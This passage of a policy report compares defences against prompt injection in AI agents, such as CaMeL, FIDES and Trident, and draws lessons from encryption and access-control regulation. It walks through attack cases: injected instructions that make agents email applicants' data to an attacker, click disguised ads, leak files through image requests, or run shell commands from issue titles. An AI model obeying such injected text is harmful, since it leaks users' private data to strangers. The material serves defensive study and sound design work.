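| No defence | 82.5% / 86.6% | 20.2% / 58.9% | None | $0.012 / $0.053 |
| CaMeL | 42.3% / 46.4% | 9.8% / 8.8% | None | $0.034 / $0.076 |
| FIDES (data labels) | 25.8% / 38.1% | 5.1% / 3.3% | None | $0.025 / $0.100 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% / 84.5% | 36.6% / 75.2% | 0.65 / 0.77 | $0.026 / $0.117 |
| Progent (runtime monitor) | 76.3% / 83.5% | 35.4% / 55.7% | 1.27 / 1.06 | $0.028 / $0.100 |
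| Trident | 68.0% / 79.4% | 54.2% / 64.4% | 0.55 / 0.58 | $0.119 / $0.144 |

Trident's developers wrote the ReplanInject benchmark themselves. In 43 of its 45 tasks, the right plan depends on content the agent has not yet read, so the benchmark is meant to be hard for designs like CaMeL. The rerun was also strict, because a refused tool call ended the task, whereas a deployed CaMeL could ask the user. With Sonnet 4.5, user approvals raised FIDES's AgentDojo score from 38 to 85 percent.

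CaMeL's own policies are the most common reason it fails to complete tasks. It completed the task in 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, a policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined reader failed to extract what the program needed.

The more encouraging results come from tests without those policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL this way in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Task success fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs for data they haven't seen. Without policies, though, CaMeL protects a customer's file no better than plan-then-execute does.

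Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a system can leak data even when each of its agents complies with the design, which matters for anyone drafting a rule about individual agents. In their example, a database agent, an orchestrator and a messaging agent all run CaMeL, and the user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database passes safely through the first two agents as data, but the orchestrator then pastes the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the request as coming from its user and emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Adding a separate channel for untrusted values closes this gap but loses about 3 more points.

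Users may mind the delay more than the expense. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that, in runs under attack, CaMeL took 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with a Gemini model, compared with 11 seconds with no defence, and used more than ten times as many input tokens. According to *ToolFence* (2026), the time goes into writing the program, rewriting it after errors, and calling the quarantined reader. Someone watching a browser agent would notice a three-minute wait, though someone who leaves an assistant to work through an inbox might not.

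### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle. The checkout page contains an instruction to log in first, and the shop then emails a one-time code. To finish, the agent has to open the inbox, find the code and type it in, though the user mentioned none of these steps. A planner that hadn't seen the page would have included them only if it guessed they might be necessary. An advertisement on the same page might contain an instruction to forward the code to a "verification" address. An agent that sticks to its original plan ignores both instructions, even though it has to follow the first one to buy the kettle.

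Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks of this kind for shopping, code repositories and daily life. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while undefended GPT-4o completed 53 percent. The test instructions prohibited agents from asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out the most obvious remedy, but that restriction probably doesn't fully explain a score of zero.

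Papers disagree on how common such tasks are. *AgentDyn* counts 6 among AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while *Trident* uses a count of 20. On either count, AgentDojo makes designs that fix the plan, and the 2025 baseline, look better than they are. The problem extends beyond CaMeL. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most cannot support tasks that depend on content.

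*Trident* grades requests by how much of the plan they leave to the content the agent reads. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves none of it. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet leaves some of the plan open but fixes the email's sender and subject. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves the whole plan open, so no policy can always tell the user's intention from an attacker's. A regulator could reasonably require a fixed plan for requests of the first kind, but could not sort products this way, because an email assistant will get all three kinds from the same user.

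Newer designs let the agent revise its plan under limits. Trident keeps Willison's rule that the planning model may see a quarantined reader's answer only if it comes from a fixed list, such as which of three approved vendors sent an invoice. It adds a monitor that counts the bits of information passed to the planner and can cut off the flow. Another model writes the policies from the user's request before the email is opened. *Kaer* (2026) takes a similar approach for groups of agents. The system may repair its plan during a task only if the repair satisfies every existing policy or the user authorises it.

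Trident completes 54 to 74 percent of ReplanInject tasks under attack, depending on the model, which is far better than CaMeL. But Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. It also completes only 22 to 41 percent of the 18 tasks where the actions to take depend on the content.

### How much of the work falls on the user

Approvals recover much of the lost usefulness by leaving the hardest decisions to a person. In the FIDES runs on ReplanInject with approvals, the planning model read text derived from untrusted data 73 percent of the time with GPT-4.1 and 90 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Once it had read that text, the user's review was the only remaining check. If a standard required FIDES but permitted approvals, security would therefore depend on the user's attention for many tasks.

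Trident asks for approval about once per attacked ReplanInject run, and only 6 to 9 percent of those requests show the attacker's action. In ordinary use hardly any would, so users would get used to approving them. No ReplanInject attack got past Trident with a user in the loop, but that result assumes the user rejects every malicious request. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of them, *Trident* estimates that at most 0.6 percent of the attacks would succeed. That is still a good result, but a tired user may wrongly approve more than one in ten.

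### Browsers, desktops and code

AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, such as "send email". An agent that operates a computer by clicking on a screen has no such tools, because the same click might close a window or delete an account.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that a fixed plan can work for computer-use agents if it covers enough possibilities. Before seeing the screen, the planner writes a program with branches for different situations, such as closing a cookie banner if there is one or not opening the browser if it is already open. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The extra planning raised token use by 1.88 times, while a version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, raised it 29.6 times.

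The isolation design reportedly keeps up to 57 percent of a frontier agent's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, and it counts a task as done if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the isolated agent completed 28 percent. It ran without data policies, and an attacker could still choose which branch of the plan it followed. In one attack, an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner got the agent to click through to the attacker's site, a step the plan allowed.

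The reported results for browsers are better. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labels the parts of a web page so that the agent can treat a shop's price as trusted and a customer's review as untrusted. The agent completed 67 to 86 percent of harmless tasks across five recent models, and with two of them it completed more than an unprotected agent did. With Opus 5.5, this was partly because hiding passwords and phishing text from the main model avoided some safety refusals. The agent needed 1.84 approvals per completed task.

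But website operators have to supply the labels, which Zverev and colleagues compare to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. They tested the design on 28 websites that they had built and labelled themselves. A standard for agents binds the firms that make them, so it cannot require website operators to label their pages.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, avoids the need for cooperation by using the browser to identify which script created each element. The model then sees one element at a time and can act only on that element, so an advertisement cannot cause a click on the checkout button. On 1,091 real web pages, the design disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks. It is slower than reading the whole page at once, although Iqbal expects processing elements in parallel would remove most of the added delay.

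The evidence is thinnest for coding agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists the places where a stranger's text can reach a coding agent, including project documentation, instruction files that load automatically, source code comments and command output. An unrestricted shell command can then read secrets or reach the network with all the user's privileges. *Twin Agent* (2026) splits the job of fixing a reported bug between two agents. The first reads the report and may pass a hint to the second, which writes the fix without seeing the report. But the second agent still has to read the code, and an attacker who can contribute to the project can put instructions there too.

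Isolation also fails to stop many attacks that plant false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that CaMeL roughly halved the success rate of these attacks, from 49 percent to between 23 and 25 percent. A firm could accept all of the design's drawbacks and still send money to a forged account.

### What vendors say they deploy

The best public overview of industry practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June 3 brief that draws on security experts inside and outside the association. It lists controls for each part of an agent. It describes CaMeL as a pattern that gives deterministic guarantees, but names no product that uses it.

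Developers protect browser agents with controls aimed at particular attack routes. The brief cites OpenAI for a system that stops agents from automatically fetching web addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker can get an agent to write private data into an address. Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Google's Chrome agent hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task, according to Iqbal. This simple form of isolation misses content that an outside script writes directly into the main page, because the browser attributes that content to the site itself. This was the case for 59 percent of third-party elements on the pages Iqbal crawled.

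Makers of office software emphasize training and detection. The Frontier Model Forum cites Google's layered strategy for Gemini, which includes reinforcement learning and classifiers that flag attacks, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a detector that customers can put in front of a model. Connectors to mail and files can ask for permission for each task. Microsoft has also released an implementation of FIDES that lets developers build office agents with data labels, but releasing it is different from shipping such agents in a product that millions of people use.

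For coding agents, the most important controls are probably those that limit the machine: sandboxes, limits on which files the agent can open, and rules about which network addresses it can reach. The brief also cites Anthropic's use of a directory of vetted outside tools, although users and businesses can add their own.

In Perplexity's submission to NIST, Li and colleagues rank these measures by maturity. They regard lists of permitted tools and human confirmation as the most mature, and report that production systems use both widely. They are more doubtful about designs like CaMeL, because someone has to define every legitimate sequence of actions in advance, which is hard when users keep making new requests. Zverev and colleagues, most of whom have worked at Microsoft, describe most deployed defences as probabilistic, meaning they depend on a model or filter responding correctly.

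Developers are thus converging on several layers of defense, usually with some control outside the model, but not on a quarantined reader, plan-then-execute or data labels. Of the four designs, the runtime monitor is closest to common practice, but the common version, a list of permitted tools, has the same weakness as ETSI's permissions provision. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing outgoing email only to approved recipients, which would keep a customer's file from reaching a stranger but would also block every reply to a new customer.

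All of this information comes from vendors, who have reasons to present their products well, and the brief does not report how many products use each measure. The brief does show which measures leading firms are willing to recommend to one another. If CaMeL were ready for general use, at least one of them would probably advertise a product built on it.

### Three documented cases

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot mentioned earlier. When the user asked a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with private files. Displaying the answer loaded an image, and the request for that image sent the private data out in its web address. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

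Whether a design rule helped would have depended on its wording. The sample clause for the email assistant would not have helped, because it keeps an email's text away from "the model that can send mail", and Copilot did not send any mail. Plan-then-execute would not have helped either, because answering the question was the plan. Data labels would have stopped the leak if the monitor treated loading an image as an outgoing message, and OpenAI's check on web addresses targets this route. An outcome-based clause that prohibited any disclosure of private data would have covered EchoLeak however the data left. A test with a fixed list of attacks might well have missed the flaw, but skilled testers with time to study the product would have had a fair chance of finding it, since Aim Security found it in much the same way.

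Li and colleagues describe a 2026 vulnerability in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to a user's files and messaging apps. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker run code on the user's machine after a single click. The model played no part in the attack, so none of the four designs would have helped, and the product would have passed a test that only planted instructions for the model to read. A standard that dealt only with injection would therefore have missed one of the year's better-known agent vulnerabilities, though an ordinary security review of the software around the model could have found it.

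The other case concerns Cline, a coding agent whose developers used an automated workflow to sort issue reports. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) describes how instructions in issue titles made a copy of that workflow run shell commands. A required design would have prevented this. A quarantined reader could have sorted the issues without shell access, and so could an ordinary agent with fewer permissions, since sorting reports hardly seems to require a shell. An outcome test would also have caught the problem easily if the testers had considered that strangers can write issue titles.

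Public cases like these are a selected sample. Researchers look for striking flaws in well-known products, firms rarely publish the attacks they stop, and a victim may never find out that an agent leaked something. The cases show which routes exist, but not how often attackers use them or which design would prevent the most harm.

### How the recommended pattern has changed since 2023

At any point since 2023, drafters could have written a plausible design rule that would have banned something researchers later recommended or customers want.

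| Date | Advice at the time | What a rule would have required | What it would exclude today |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Willison's dual-LLM pattern | The model that plans never reads untrusted text, apart from choices from a fixed list | SPIDES when it reveals hidden text, and Iqbal's browser agent |
| March 2025 | CaMeL | The agent fixes its program before reading anything untrusted, and an interpreter checks data labels at each call | Trident, and most agents that have to replan |
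| October 2025 | Meta's "Rule of Two" | No agent combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication | The email assistant, even with CaMeL |
| November 2026 | Trident and Kaer | The agent may replan, but only within policies that untrusted content cannot rewrite | Agents that follow instructions in content without such policies |

The Rule of Two builds on Willison's warning about the combination in the third row of the table, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum presents the rule as an option for higher-risk uses while research on injection matures. It is the easiest of these rules to inspect but also the least precise.

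Between March 2025 and November 2026, some of the leading research moved from fixing an agent's plan in advance to letting the agent revise it. Publishing a standard takes a good part of that time. ETSI allowed almost ten months just for the national publication of its baseline standard. A clause requiring CaMeL's design, if drafted in spring 2025, could have come into use just as researchers were publishing designs that don't comply with it.

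Willison's proposal, CaMeL, Trident and both new browser designs all place ordinary software between the model and its tools to carry out or refuse the actions the model proposes. A rule written in 2023 that required only this would still fit all of them. It would also fit an agent whose software approves everything, so the rule would also have to require the software to take account of untrusted content that may have influenced the action. No more specific pattern has a record of both completing ordinary work and being used in products, so it is hard to justify requiring one for agents in general. The case for requiring one is stronger for narrow jobs such as sorting issue reports, where the agent needs little from the text it reads and loses almost nothing when a quarantined reader handles it.

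## Regulatory history: encryption

No agent design yet has a track record in products that would justify a general mandate, but regulators have specified encryption algorithms for almost fifty years. This makes compliance easy to check, and one of the specified algorithms has lasted since 2001. But specifying algorithms has also kept weak ones in use for years after researchers warned about them, and at least once regulators specified an algorithm that the US government had probably sabotaged.

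### DES and AES

In the early 1970s, the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the public to submit an encryption algorithm. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977. According to *The History of AES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), some cryptographers objected to the closed design process, wondered whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had added a trap door, and considered the key too short.

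The suspicion of a trap door seems to have been wrong. In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method for attacking ciphers, which DES resisted unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the method and kept it secret.

The critics were right that the key was too short. It has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker with enough hardware can try them all. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could do so in about a day. By 1993, Michael Wiener had designed one that would cost $1 million and take a few hours, yet the government renewed the standard that same year. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

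A rule requiring demonstrated resistance would not necessarily have retired DES sooner. Nobody publicly cracked a DES message by trying keys until 1997, so the algorithm would have passed a practical test for twenty years. The early warnings were based on calculations, and the government was slow to act on them.

NIST chose the replacement very differently, through an open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) that it announced in 1997. It accepted 15 candidates the following year. The designers published their designs in full, and anyone, including rival teams, could try to break them. Cryptographers found an attack on one candidate, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST used a first round of analysis to choose five finalists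 and a second to choose the winner. The winner, Rijndael, was designed by two Belgian cryptographers and became the standard in 2001. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) calls the process a cooperative effort by government, industry and academia.

AES keys have at least 128 bits, so AES has at least 2⁷² times as many possible keys as DES. The first attack on the full 128-bit version, published in 2011, was only about four times faster than trying every key.

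Even a good cipher does not guarantee a secure product. Ciphers like DES and AES encrypt data in small blocks, and the simplest way of using them turns identical blocks into identical encrypted blocks. Adobe protected its customers' passwords this way with Triple DES, a strengthened version of DES that NIST still approved. After attackers stole the file in 2013, anyone who saw it could tell which customers shared a password and could work out many passwords from the customers' own hints, without breaking the cipher. Adobe's system would have met a rule that required only Triple DES, just as Dongol's agent that quotes private notes to an attacker would meet a rule that required only the quarantined reader.

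### Certifying the product

FIPS 140, a standard first issued in 1994, requires US federal agencies to buy encryption in validated modules. A module is the software library or chip that does the cryptography. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to check the module's design, its handling of keys and whether its algorithms produce correct results. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

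The checks are useful. In NIST's early figures, laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the modules they tested. But the certificate covers only one version of the module. If the vendor fixes a security bug, the new version has no certificate until it goes through the process again, which has sometimes taken more than a year. In the meantime, an agency has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one it is not supposed to use.

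Long after vendors started complaining, NIST added a faster route for fixes to publicly listed vulnerabilities, and in 2025 FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, gave providers more room to run patched versions of validated modules.

This problem would be worse for agents because their models change so often. FIPS 140 suggests a partial solution in which only a small component, such as a runtime monitor, is certified. The certificate could then remain valid when the model changes, though it would not show that the whole agent was secure.

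### A back door in a named algorithm

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so products need a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard that named four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. NIST published the points without explaining where they came from.

The generator keeps a secret number s. In slightly simplified form, each step works like this:

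1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs the x-coordinate of the result, minus 16 bits.
2. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of that result as the new s.

Suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees one output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

> d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the new s and therefore every later output. Anyone else would find d practically impossible to calculate, but whoever chose the points could have chosen d first.

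Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anybody knew d, and NIST left the generator in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden indicating that the NSA had written the standard and planted the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and it dropped the generator from the next edition.

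Dual_EC_DRBG was slower than its alternatives, so few firms had a technical reason to choose it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. The standard let firms generate their own points, which would have closed the back door, but Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL software project reported in 2013 that a product had to use the original points to get its FIPS 140 certificate. OpenSSL's own version of the generator passed the certification laboratories' tests despite a bug that stopped it from working at all.

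Testing the generator's output would not have exposed the back door, because the numbers look nearly random to anyone who doesn't know d. Shumow and Ferguson found it by reading the design, so this case supports inspecting designs, though it also counts against naming them in standards. The selection process matters too, since NIST named both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG but chose only AES through an open competition. An agency or vendor that wanted a weak agent design in a standard would find it easier to get one through a small drafting committee than through an open competition.

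### The payment-card deadline

The payment-card industry's security standard binds shops and banks through their contracts. Until 2015, its requirement to use "strong cryptography" for card data sent over public networks gave SSL/TLS as an example. SSL was the original protocol for secure web connections, and TLS replaced it.

In October 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE that lets someone on the same network recover data from a connection using SSL 3.0. In April 2015, the card industry's standards council announced that SSL and early versions of TLS no longer counted as strong cryptography. New systems had to avoid them immediately, and existing systems had until June 30, 2016 to stop using them.

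That December, the council postponed the deadline to June 30, 2018. Merchants and banks had told it that the change would take longer than expected, partly because customers with old devices could not connect any other way. Firms had to write a migration plan in the meantime, and some payment terminals could keep using the old protocols if the known attacks did not work on them. So merchants could comply with the standard for more than three years after POODLE while using a protocol the council considered weak.

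The delay may still have been right, since a shop that cannot take payments also harms its customers. But the delay shows that regulators can change a list much faster than firms can change their systems. A later edition of the standard added a customised approach, which lets firms meet an objective in their own way.

A rule can also create weaknesses that remain after it is relaxed. In the 1990s, US export controls limited the strength of encryption in products sold abroad, so developers built deliberately weak options into SSL. The government had relaxed the controls by 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted those options and that an attacker could make some modern browsers use them.

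### Rules that leave the method open

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the "state of the art", the cost, and what they do with the data. The article mentions encryption as a measure to use "as appropriate", but specifies no algorithm or key length.

The "state of the art" wording has not needed an amendment each time a protocol became outdated. A cipher stops being state of the art once researchers break it, and firms should then stop using it even if no regulator has updated a list. Most firms don't follow cryptography research, though, and want somebody to tell them what to use. The Danish data protection authority announced in 2018 that companies would have to encrypt emails containing sensitive personal data, and its guidance named a TLS version. Technical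 agencies and industry groups publish similar advice. The law can stay general because guidance, which is easier to update, names the specific methods.

Under the Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, encryption is "addressable", which means a hospital must assess whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If the hospital decides against encryption, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. This is close to an equivalence route, except that nobody has to approve the hospital's reasoning in advance.

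Open wording can be hard to enforce. The US health department fined the MD Anderson Cancer Center $4.3 million after the loss of a laptop and two USB drives with unencrypted patient data. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the fine. It held that the rule required a "mechanism" for encrypting data, and that the hospital had one, even though staff had not used it on those devices. A clause requiring an agent to have "a mechanism for separating untrusted content" could fail the same way.

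In January 2025, the department proposed to abolish the addressable category and make encryption mandatory, with a few exceptions. The proposal is not in force. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record software, reports in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the department has taken the final rule off its current agenda and that July 2027 is now the earliest date for it.

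Even the mandatory version would not specify an algorithm, because it refers only to "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association complains that firms would have to guess what this means and that enforcement would be uneven. It wants the department to cite a named source, as the department's guidance on data breaches already does with NIST publications. Technology trade associations, by contrast, asked NIST for flexibility on agents. One likely reason is that encryption has trusted lists to cite, whereas agent containment has no prevailing standards.

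Such references can also become outdated. The health software companies' preferred source is a set of federal cybersecurity guidelines that the association itself dates to 2023, and the programme behind it has published nothing new since 2024.

### Whether encryption reduced the loss of patient data

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied what happened when US hospitals adopted encryption. They combined several years of data on which hospitals used encryption software and electronic patient records with data on publicised losses of patient data.

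Hospitals with more digital records had more breaches, but Miller and Tucker found no evidence that encryption reduced the number of publicised losses. Losses from internal fraud or missing computer equipment increased. They point out that encryption does not stop insiders entitled to read the data, and that it works only if an organisation manages its data carefully.

The result is more surprising because many US states require firms to tell people when their data leaks but exempt encrypted data (a "safe harbour"). Encryption should have reduced publicised losses even if hospitals lost just as many laptops, since they could leave the encrypted ones unreported. Perhaps staff became careless once they thought the data was safe, or perhaps hospitals encrypted some machines and lost others.

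The study can't show which explanation is right, or whether encryption caused the increase. Hospitals chose when to adopt it, and those that expected trouble may have adopted it first. Hospitals with better security may also have noticed more of their losses. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, since a thief can do little with a properly encrypted laptop.

The study is still a warning against rewarding a firm merely for owning a particular safeguard. If a law protected suppliers of email assistants from liability because they had installed a quarantined reader, suppliers would have less reason to worry about what else that component could see. Federal breach rules for health data tie the exemption more closely to the result, because they exempt a hospital only if the lost data itself was unreadable, which normally means the thief did not also get the key. A safe harbour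 for agents could similarly require that the monitor controlled the tool through which the data left.

### Retiring algorithms on a schedule

Regulators have learned to set end dates for algorithms in advance. The largest current example is the planned retirement of RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections and digital signatures. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but spies can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later if one is built.

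In August 2024, NIST published three standards to replace quantum-vulnerable cryptography, followed by a draft timetable that November. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out on October 27, 2026. It makes the old algorithms "deprecated" after 2030, meaning organisations may keep using them but must accept some risk, and "disallowed" after 2035. NIST estimates that the full change could take 10 to 20 years (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). An executive order requires the most sensitive federal systems to switch earlier, by the end of 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for signatures.

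NIST had planned to ban the shorter RSA keys from 2031, but its draft only deprecated them so that organisations would not have to change algorithms twice, according to the draft text reproduced by NAESB, an energy standards body. The final version deprecates all approved key sizes, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. Symmetric ciphers such as AES are much less exposed to quantum computers, and slides by NIST's Regenscheid (2026) list those with at least 128 bits of security as still approved.

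A timetable gives firms years to prepare, but many won't use that time. According to EconoTimes, an October 2026 Government Accountability Office report found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory steps it examined. The table compares how long rules have kept algorithms after a serious public warning.

| Named algorithm or protocol | Serious public warning | End of approval | Gap |
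|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977, key too short | 2005 | 28 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2007, possible back door | 2013–2015 | 6 to 8 years |
| SSL 3.0 for card payments | 2014, POODLE | 2018 | Under 4 years |
| RSA and elliptic curves | 1994, Shor's algorithm | After 2035 (planned) | Over 41 years |

The long gap for RSA is partly reasonable, because a quantum computer powerful enough to break it does not yet exist and good replacements took decades to develop. Injected instructions already work on deployed agents, so gaps like these would be unacceptable in a rule about agents.

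AI has made the timetable less certain. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

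These findings do not seem to have changed any official US list so far. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to find and remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that none of those methods had been approved for such systems. The NSA also left the post-quantum standards unchanged and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. According to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, NIST named no weakened algorithm in its statement but promised a more aggressive timetable soon.

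Google has already gone further. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published the same day, announces that from March 15, 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, a common elliptic curve that NIST approves. Website owners who depend on those authorities have just over three months to get new certificates. Soghoian reports a rumour that somebody has broken P-256 in the cryptographers' sense, which can be far from a practical attack. Google can make websites change faster than NIST can because most of their visitors use Chrome. Makers of popular agent platforms may have similar power over the tools that connect to them.

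Naming algorithms helps here, since Google could single out P-256 only because certificates record which algorithm they use. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. A standard for agents could similarly require firms to record which containment design each product uses and to keep that design replaceable.

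### How agent designs differ from ciphers

AES had been through about three years of public attack before it became a standard, and its designers knew exactly what it had to achieve. Imagine that an attacker can send any inputs to a sealed box. The box contains either the cipher E with a random secret key K, or a random reshuffling π of all possible blocks. The attacker A outputs 1 to guess that it is the cipher, and the cipher is secure if

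> | Pr[A guesses 1 with E under K] − Pr[A guesses 1 with π] |

is tiny for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. Nobody has to judge what the user intended or whether a message was harmful, and the definition is the same for a bank and a hospital. AES is also a component with a fixed input and output, so a firm can put it in a product without changing what the product does. An agent design usually restricts which tasks the product can do.

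No one has proved that AES meets the formal definition of a secure cipher. People trust it because many skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed. The best agent designs, by contrast, have security proofs under stated assumptions, but few attackers have tested them.

Dongol's fence, which takes away an agent's tools as soon as it reads untrusted text, is probably the agent design most like a cipher. It has an exact security definition and a machine-checked theorem, and it is simple enough for an inspector to check. But the proof is only from November 2026, and real products often violate its assumptions. Standards bodies could consider naming the fence for agents that never need to contact anyone after reading untrusted text.

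Noninterference, the property behind data labels, has been in the research literature since 1982, and Garby and colleagues proved a version of it for agents. Particular systems that use labels are less mature, as the two leaks in CaMeL's tracking show. Such leaks are normal for a young design, but they are a good reason to wait before requiring that design in a rule.

The terms "quarantined reader" and "plan-then-execute" each cover a family of systems, some secure and some not, and neither design has its own security definition. Requiring one of them in a standard would be like requiring "a block cipher" without specifying which one or how to use it.

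NIST could try to close the gap with a competition like the one for AES. Teams would publish complete designs, and everyone else would attack them on a common set of tasks, using a stand-in model that obeys every injected instruction. The AES competition took almost five years from announcement to standard, which is a long time in the development of agents. But AI systems can now find weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed, so they could probably do much of the attacking, and a few months of their attacks might test the designs as well as years of attacks tested the AES candidates.

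## Regulatory history: access control and passwords

The Orange Book, in which the US Defense Department set out how to build a secure operating system, is a closer precedent for requiring agent designs than ciphers, which are only components. Computer makers added the simpler features it described but rarely built its more ambitious architectures. Password rules were adopted much more widely, on weaker evidence, and many organisations kept them long after NIST had changed its advice. Rules that require a second proof of identity have a better record, probably because they specify broad categories and let organisations choose the product.

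### The Orange Book's classes

In 1970 the US Air Force wanted a mainframe that could hold classified information while people without security clearances used the same machine. A government panel had just concluded that existing technology could not do this safely. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the research that followed. The main idea of that research was the reference monitor, which checks every request for access.

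The department first planned to have contractors build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate the products that computer companies already sold. The criteria came out in 1983, and a revised edition, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, followed in 1985. They sort systems into seven classes, each adding requirements to the one before. The last column totals Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

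| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that fail the other classes) | Not listed |
| C1 | Users log in and control who can access their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system logs each person's actions and clears leftover data before reusing storage | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model and a modular structure that separates security-critical code | 6 |
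| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design | 4 |

The Orange Book used both approaches now under discussion for agents. Confidence in a system came mostly from testing in the lower classes and more from the system's structure in the higher ones.

### What mandatory access control required

In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it. This gives little protection against a malicious program, which runs with its user's privileges and can copy whatever that user can read. From B1 upwards, the operating system enforces rules that users cannot override. Every process and every file has a label with a level c, such as Secret, and a set of categories K, such as particular projects. The rules are:

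> A process may read a file only if c(process) ≥ c(file) and K(process) ⊇ K(file). A process may write to a file only if c(process) ≤ c(file) and K(process) ⊆ K(file).

The second rule stops the malicious program. Suppose an officer working at the Secret level runs a game with hidden code that copies documents. The code can read Secret documents but cannot write them to a file that people without clearance can open, so the documents stay safe even though the officer suspects nothing. Data labels protect the email assistant's customer files in much the same way.

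Mandatory access control also made ordinary work difficult. In the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a system built on these rules was almost unusable for email between people with different clearances. Under the second rule, an officer working at the Secret level could not send an uncleared colleague even a note about lunch. Developers got around this by exempting some "trusted processes" from the rules, but Lipner notes that the exemptions undermined the mathematical model. When a monitor blocks harmless replies, developers of email assistants face the same choice between keeping the rules intact and adding exemptions.

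### Why few products reached the higher classes

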